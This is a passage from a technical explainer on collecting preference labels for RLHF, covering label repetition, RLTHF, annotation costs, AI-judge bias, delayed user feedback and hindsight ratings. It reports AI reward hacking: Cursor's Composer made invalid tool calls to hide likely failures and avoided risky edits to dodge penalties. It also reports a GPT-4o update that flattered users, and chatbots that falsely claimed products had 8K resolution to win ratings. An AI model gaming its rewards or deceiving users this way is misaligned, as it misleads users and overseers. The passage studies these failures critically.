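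A team can also ask for a third opinion only when the first two raters disagree, since a third can't change the majority if they agree. With 25% errors, two raters disagree on 37.5% of pairs, so the average number of labels per pair falls from 3 to 2.375 and the break-even point falls from 1.25 to about 0.54. HelpSteer2's rule of adding two raters after a strong disagreement follows similar reasoning. The disputed pairs then have to wait for a second round of labelling, and a weekly pipeline can accommodate that delay more easily than OpenAI's half-hour one could.

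Taking the majority also loses information, because 3–0 and 2–1 votes become the same label. A 3–0 vote is wrong only 3.6% of the time here, while a 2–1 vote is wrong 25% of the time, exactly as often as a single label, because two of its votes cancel. Weighting the votes accordingly raises the value of three labels from 0.47 to about 0.52. Discarding every 2–1 pair, roughly as NVIDIA's tie rule does with slight preferences, would lose about a quarter of that value.

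The calculation's assumptions matter more than its exact figures. Real errors are concentrated on close pairs, where further opinions help little and the calculation overstates the value of split votes. Three annotators who share a habit provide no more information than one of them. The (1 − 2ε)² rule also understates the harm of errors on clear pairs, so it undervalues repeated labels. But it ignores the benefit of variety, which favours new pairs, since labelling three new pairs gives a reward model data on three prompts instead of one. A team still needs some repeated items to measure how much its annotators disagree.

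### How RLTHF chooses pairs for people

RLTHF starts from a dataset of unlabelled pairs and proceeds as follows:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o mini and gave it a short description of the task and criteria.
2. A reward model trains on those labels. Software then calculates how much higher it scores the chosen answer than the rejected one in each pair, and sorts the pairs by this gap.
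3. The sorted gaps form a curve that is steep at both ends and flatter in the middle. The software finds the two bends. Pairs above the upper bend have large positive gaps and are probably labelled correctly, while many pairs below the lower bend are probably wrong.
4. At the very bottom are pairs whose gaps are at least as negative as the upper bend is positive. The software reverses these labels without asking anyone. People label pairs starting from that point, where the reward model is less sure.
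5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that look most reliable. The four copies keep the far more numerous AI labels from drowning out the human ones.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat. The final reward model labels the whole dataset, which then goes into DPO.

The sorting resembles the preference-strength method used to audit HH-RLHF, but RLTHF mostly sends low-gap pairs to people to judge instead of correcting them automatically.

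In the main experiments, the cycle ran on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter per round, or about 1,600 of HH-RLHF's 161,000 training pairs. After people had labelled 6% of the full HH-RLHF dataset, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs had risen from 74.7% to 89.6%. On OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% after they had labelled 7%. Policies trained on the resulting labels beat their starting model 58.1% of the time on HH-RLHF and 62.3% on TL;DR, compared with 55.7% and 60.2% for policies trained on full human labels.

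### What the 6–7% figure depends on

When RLTHF required a human label, the software looked it up in the flipped version of the dataset described earlier, so nobody labelled anything new for these experiments. A reward model trained on all the human labels had determined which labels to flip. The 6% result therefore depends on a reference standard that took 100% of the human labels to build and is unusually easy for a reward model to match.

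The stand-in annotators were also never wrong by that standard, although RLTHF sends people the pairs that real annotators would find hardest. If people mislabelled 30% of the 9,660 pairs selected from HH-RLHF, they would add about 2,900 wrong labels, and the fourfold repetition would make these count as 11,600. Xu and colleagues give this danger as their reason for the flips, since without the flips the existing human mistakes would have been among the pairs RLTHF selects.

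The saving also has two sources. People label 6% of HH-RLHF, which is 24% of the quarter that the method uses and nearly as many pairs as GPT-4o got wrong there. Choosing which pairs people label therefore cuts the labelling by a factor of four, and using only a quarter of the dataset cuts it by another factor of four. Ordinary human labelling could achieve much of the second cut too, because Shen and colleagues found that a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels or fewer gives nearly full accuracy. A fairer baseline would be a reward model trained only on a random human-labelled sample. Xu and colleagues' "Random" baseline instead adds the human labels to a dataset that GPT-4o has labelled, where most of GPT-4o's mistakes remain.

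Which pairs humans label seems to matter within the experiment. With the same number of human labels on HH-RLHF, random selection gave a win rate of 52.5%, compared with 58.1% for RLTHF. That gap is well beyond sampling error with 4,000 test prompts, though repeating the training runs would make it more convincing.

Deployments could combine the two approaches in this section by having three people label each pair that RLTHF selects. Repeated labels are most worthwhile at this point, because the team has already obtained an AI label, trained a reward model and spent some time waiting. Using three people would raise the human effort from 6% to 18% of full labelling and reduce the chance of copying one person's mistake four times.

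### The wait that each round adds

Every round requires the team to train a reward model, rank the pairs, send out a batch and wait for it to come back. Suppose that this takes three days on top of the labelling itself, and that annotators can label 2,000 pairs a day:

| Plan for HH-RLHF | Human labels | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Label everything at once | 161,000 | 84 |
| Selected pairs, one batch | 9,660 | 8 |
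| Selected pairs, two batches | 9,660 | 11 |
| Selected pairs, six batches | 9,660 | 23 |

The main result took about six rounds at the default batch size. Spreading the labels over several rounds improved accuracy by up to 4.2% compared with collecting them all at once, but an early comparison of rounds of 4% and 8% showed no clear difference. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend about two batches, since each extra round adds computing time and another round trip to the human annotators.

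Later rounds correct labels on the same set of answers. If the policy is frozen, the only drawback is the delay. But if a team trains a new policy every week, as Anthropic did, a 23-day cycle would produce very accurate labels for answers from three policies ago.

### How long a comparison takes and what it costs

Comparing long written answers takes much longer than the few seconds that contractors spent on each pair of robot or Atari clips. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *onPanda*, timed three trained annotators on 21 image-description prompts. The annotators took a median of 336 seconds and a mean of 684 to rank four answers to one prompt.

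The mean is better for planning a budget, since the company pays for the slow prompts too. A ranking of four answers gives six comparisons, so the mean is 114 seconds per comparison. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, that is $3.80 per ranking, or 63 cents per comparison. At $60 an hour for a specialist, it is $11.40 per ranking, or $1.90 per comparison. These figures leave out recruitment, training, review and the vendor's margin. The six comparisons aren't independent, because misjudging one answer can make three of them wrong.

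The gap between the median and the mean also matters for delay, because a few hard prompts can hold up an online system that needs every label in a batch before it continues.

Two-way comparisons of text may well be faster, and three annotators are too few for a general estimate. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had more to do per comparison because they also wrote a 10-to-50-word justification and could search the web to check facts.

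Yang and colleagues developed onPanda as another way to use the same time. The annotator finds the first wrong word in an answer, replaces it, and lets the model continue from there. This took a median of 330 seconds and a mean of 516, and produced 7.4 preference pairs per prompt by matching corrected answers with earlier versions. It also guaranteed a usable answer, while the best of four ranked answers was good enough for only 11 of the 21 prompts. The current model writes all but a few words, so the pairs are fresh. But the reward model mostly learns from them how to fix a particular mistake, and may learn less about choosing between two quite different answers.

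### AI labels and mistakes that repeat

At 114 seconds each, 161,000 comparisons would take people about 5,100 hours. If a language model needs two seconds per pair and a team runs 100 copies at once, the same work takes just under an hour. The team doesn't have to schedule annotators, and it can add a revised guideline to the prompt the same afternoon. This nearly eliminates the delay from annotation and makes it practical to label every new policy's answers before training continues.

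At that speed, an AI judge doesn't need to be more accurate than a person to be worthwhile. A team could compensate for independent errors by buying more labels, but one model judging 161,000 pairs applies the same biases to all of them. If it overrates long answers, the reward model will learn that long answers are better, and ten times as many labels will reinforce that error.

Asking the same model repeatedly helps only a little. Wang and colleagues used HelpSteer3-Preference to train a reward model that writes a critique before scoring an answer. On JudgeBench, whose questions have correct answers, the model judged 75.1% of pairs correctly. Averaging 32 attempts per answer raised this to 78.6%. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 32 attempts would have been wrong on about one pair in a thousand, so nearly all of the mistakes must have been ones the model kept making.

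HelpSteer2-Preference cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 and Claude judges favoured an answer because of its position in 25% to 75% of cases, compared with a 5-point imbalance in NVIDIA's human labels. Showing each pair in both orders largely corrects this position bias, but it doesn't correct a judge's preference for a certain style.

There are signs that reward models inherit such preferences. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included GPT-4's judgments. The two scored within 2.2 points of each other on Chat-Hard questions where people had decided the right answer, but Skywork's model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided it. The models differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4's labels caused the gap, but it does show how a test labelled by the same judge as the training data could make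 a shared bias look like accuracy.

RLTHF's ablation points to the same limit. Accuracy on HH-RLHF rose from 75.0% to 75.7% over five rounds without human labels, and reached 87.7% with them. These experiments used GPT-4o mini. Current models presumably make fewer mistakes, but that wouldn't make the remaining ones independent.

Targeted labelling may also miss the most consistent mistakes. If GPT-4o always picks the longer answer, the reward model learns that rule well and gives those pairs large positive gaps. This puts them above the upper bend, where RLTHF keeps the AI label. Xu and colleagues have people check some of these pairs before the first round, but fewer than 0.1% of the data, or at most about 160 pairs for HH-RLHF. That would show whether GPT-4o had badly misunderstood the task, but could easily miss a bias that affects 2% of the pairs. Setting aside a quarter of each round's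 human labels for randomly chosen confident pairs would add about 400 checks per round.

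## Late and missing feedback from product users

A company with a popular product can also collect labels from its customers, who rate answers, accept or ignore suggestions, and correct mistakes later. These labels cost little, and they start out more up to date than most labels from paid annotators because they are about the model the company offers now. Users also know what they wanted from the answer, which an annotator has to guess.

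Product users aren't hired to give feedback, and most see a single answer and say nothing about it. The company can't easily use test questions or repeated items to check those who do respond. Some of the most useful signals, such as a shopper returning a product or a programmer deleting suggested code, appear only after the user has tried the result.

### Why silence is not approval

A user who gives no rating may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed the mistake yet. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are bad. If 2% of satisfied users click thumbs-up and 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down, the company receives 18 positive ratings and 10 negative ones. It would estimate that 36% of the answers are bad if it counted only the ratings, or 1% if it treated silence as approval. The true figure is 10%, and 90 of the 972 silent users got a bad answer.

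The company can't work out the 10% from these 28 ratings unless it knows how often each group responds. It could ask a random sample of users directly, though some of them won't reply either.

### Correcting for rejections that haven't arrived

Late feedback is easier to correct for than missing feedback, as long as the delays follow a known pattern. Suppose users eventually reject 10% of answers, but only 40% of those rejections arrive within a day. After one day, the company sees a rejection rate of 4%. Dividing that 4% by 0.4 gives the eventual rate of 10%.

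This is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed event counts as 1 divided by the probability of observing it. A first-day rejection therefore counts as 2.5. If 80% of rejections arrive within a week, each rejection of an answer that is now a week old counts as 1.25.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 answers, the first-day estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.9 once every rejection has arrived. Matching that precision on the first day would take about 2.7 times as many answers.

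A larger risk is that the delay pattern changes. Suppose a new model makes subtler mistakes, so that users eventually reject 15% of its answers but only 20% of those rejections arrive on the first day. The company sees a first-day rejection rate of 3%, divides it by the old first-day share of 0.4 and gets 7.5%, so the new model looks better than the old one although it is worse. Even a correct estimate covers only the rejections that users eventually report.

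Long delays are common in some products. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) cites figures from the advertising company Criteo, where 35% of feedback arrived within an hour, half within a day, and 13% took two weeks.

### Comparisons in which silence favours one option

Missing labels can do more harm in comparisons, because a missing response may look like a preference. Yi and colleagues give the example of a shopper who is looking at product A while the site suggests product B. Until the shopper clicks on B, they appear in the data to prefer A, even if they haven't compared the two yet.

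Researchers study this as a dueling bandit problem, in which a system repeatedly shows two options, learns only which one the person prefers, and tries to show good options while it is still learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version with late labels. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system receives a set of options, each described by d features, and picks the one with the highest estimated score.
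2. It picks a second option that either also looks good or has a very uncertain score relative to the first.
3. The person's preference follows the Bradley–Terry model and arrives after a random delay. The system ignores labels that take more than M rounds.
4. The system estimates the scores again from the labels it has.

The method assumes that the team knows ρ, the probability that a label arrives within M rounds. For a past pair in which the first option's score is higher by z, the loss is

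−u log σ(z) − (1 − u) log σ(−z)

where u is 1/ρ if a label for the first option has arrived in time, and 0 otherwise. The full loss adds a penalty on large parameters.

Say 70% of people prefer the first option and ρ is 0.4. Out of 100 pairs, 28 labels arrive for the first option, 12 arrive for the second, and 60 never arrive. The first option would seem to win only 28% of the time without the weights, but weighting each label by 1/ρ = 2.5 gives it 28 × 2.5 = 70 wins out of 100.

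However, u is 0 both when the person chose the second option and when nothing arrived, so the loss doesn't use the 12 labels for the second option. A team that can tell these cases apart could drop the 60 pairs with no feedback. That also gives 28/40 = 70%, with less than half the variance. The weights are necessary when only one of the two choices is recorded, as with the shopper. With these weights, the loss on a single pair has no lower bound, as in robust DPO, so the penalty on large parameters has to keep the score gap from growing without limit.

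Recent pairs need separate treatment because their labels have had fewer than M rounds to arrive. Wang and colleagues divide by ρ anyway, which temporarily favours the second option. Yi and colleagues earlier corrected for the chance of arrival at each pair's age, but this requires knowing the whole delay distribution. They also offer a method that needs only the average delay.

The main theoretical result of Wang and colleagues concerns regret, which measures how far the chosen options fall short of the best available one. With f for an option's true score, regret is the sum over all T rounds of

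2f(best) − f(first) − f(second)

They prove that, with high probability and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, regret grows no faster than

(√d + M) d√T / (ρκ)

where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the relevant scores. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero despite the delays. The paper's abstract gives the bound as d√T, which leaves out the effect of the delay. With 20 features, a window of 100 rounds and 80% of labels arriving in time, the full expression is about 24 times its value with immediate labels. This is an upper limit, so the actual cost of delay could be much smaller. A second version of the method replaces the linear score with a very wide neural network and has a similar bound.

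The team tested both versions on artificial data and on 29 tasks that each involved choosing a prompt for a language model from 500 candidates. A prompt's true score was its accuracy on 50 examples, so the tests didn't involve human opinions. Both versions had lower regret than methods that left out pending labels or filled them in with the model's own predictions.

It isn't clear why Wang and colleagues' method did better. They credit the removal of bias, but leaving out pending labels shouldn't cause bias if the delay has nothing to do with the preference. Real delays may depend on the preference, however. Yi and colleagues point out that people may hesitate longer over close comparisons, in which case a single ρ would be wrong for many pairs.

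### Training Cursor's models on user behaviour

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains some of its models on what programmers do with their output. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe this for Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

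0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best if it makes a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of use, and the gain came from showing them fewer unwanted ones. Tab largely avoids the problem of missing feedback because a user who doesn't accept a suggestion has in effect rejected it, though acceptance doesn't show that the code works.

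Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, and that collecting responses, training, testing and deploying takes about five hours in total. Nearly all the training data therefore come from the current policy. In an A/B test, the rate at which edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The post gives no margins of error.

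Cursor disclosed two ways in which its model Composer learned to avoid bad rewards. Composer uses tool calls to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. It stopped when the team began counting those examples as negative. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. The team saw the rate of edits falling and changed the reward.

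In both cases, the policy influenced which of its failures got a negative label. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks fail, and the policy learns to break the tool call on 20 of them. Discarding those 20 lowers the recorded failure rate from 30% to 12.5%, although no more tasks have succeeded. Inverse-probability weighting can't correct this if it uses an arrival rate measured on an earlier policy.

Jackson and colleagues argue that fooling real users is harder than exploiting a simulated test, so each exploit works like a bug report. Their argument is plausible for failures that users notice.

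### User ratings and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Users may also like answers that are bad for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User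 ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

Ratings were therefore one suspected cause among several, and neither account reports a test that removes one change at a time. Changes that look harmless individually can combine to favor flattery. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 4 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 3 points. Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead by 1 point, but both together put the flattering answer ahead by 2.

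Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in its A/B tests seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and none of the launch evaluations measured it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users and later called this the wrong decision. Its A/B tests used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so any bias towards agreeable answers in the training ratings probably affected the tests too.

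OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates. In its first account, OpenAI had said it was changing how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

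Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested whether people give more useful feedback once they know how things turned out. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Their main experiments used a chatbot that helps a shopper choose between three products. The chatbot can see all the product details, while the shopper has to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the shopper and provided the labels:

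1. The simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. With immediate feedback, it compares two such interactions straight away. With hindsight feedback, it first sees a simulated outcome, such as whether the product meets its requirements.
3. The chatbot trains on 10,000 comparisons, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that works with a separate reward model.

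The team also calculated the shopper's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. The results for Llama 2 7B were as follows, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
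| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbots trained on immediate feedback got nearly perfect ratings but left the simulated shoppers worse off than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

The team then recruited 200 people to use one of two Llama 3 8B chatbots, both trained on simulated labels. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate:

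| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the difference between the first ratings has a standard error of about 0.14 points, so one can't tell the helpful chatbot from the harmful one by those ratings. The second ratings differ by 1.06 points, with a standard error of about 0.19. For the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback, people's first ratings correlated with their true utility. The researchers found no significant correlation for the other chatbot, perhaps because it had learned to win good ratings whether or not its advice was sound.

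Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the prediction. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the chatbot can influence that expectation. Hindsight simulation predicts the outcome separately, without relying on the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating a product's features doesn't improve the predicted outcome. The simulation doesn't have to be very accurate. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes itself, PPO training still reached a true utility of 0.12.

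They also prove a limit on the error that remains when an evaluator sees only N steps of the consequences. The part still unseen can change the difference in value between two interactions by at most

γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N = 0, about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

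### When waiting gives a better label

Waiting for the outcome helps when it reveals something the user couldn't judge at first, such as whether a television really has 8K resolution. It adds little when the user is judging tone or clarity. The outcome also has to depend mainly on the answer. It did in the shopping study, where a table of features determined whether a product was suitable, but whether a necklace succeeds as a gift also depends on the recipient and on luck.

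Suppose good advice works out 70% of the time and bad advice 50% of the time. If one person follows the good advice and another follows the bad, their results differ half the time. The good advice has the better outcome in 70% of those cases, so labels based on outcomes are wrong in the other 30%. That error rate is high, but the errors are random, so more labels can average them out. Collecting more immediate ratings would not remove their bias towards flattering answers.

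Some mistakes never produce a late label. Participants in the shopping study who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

Late labels also become stale if training continues. With a new version every five hours, a label that takes a week to arrive applies to a policy about 34 versions old. Jackson and colleagues expect this trade-off to matter more as Composer takes on longer tasks, because users will respond less often but judge a finished result.

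A company can instead use late signals to evaluate its product. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe Cursor's "Keep Rate", the share of an agent's code changes that remain after fixed intervals. Cursor uses it in A/B tests of its harness, the software that connects a model to the user's files and tools. Cursor also has a language model read users' next messages, counting a move to another feature as a good sign and a pasted error report as a bad one. Both measures partly treat a lack of complaint as approval, but users may keep faulty code or move on because they haven't found the bug yet.
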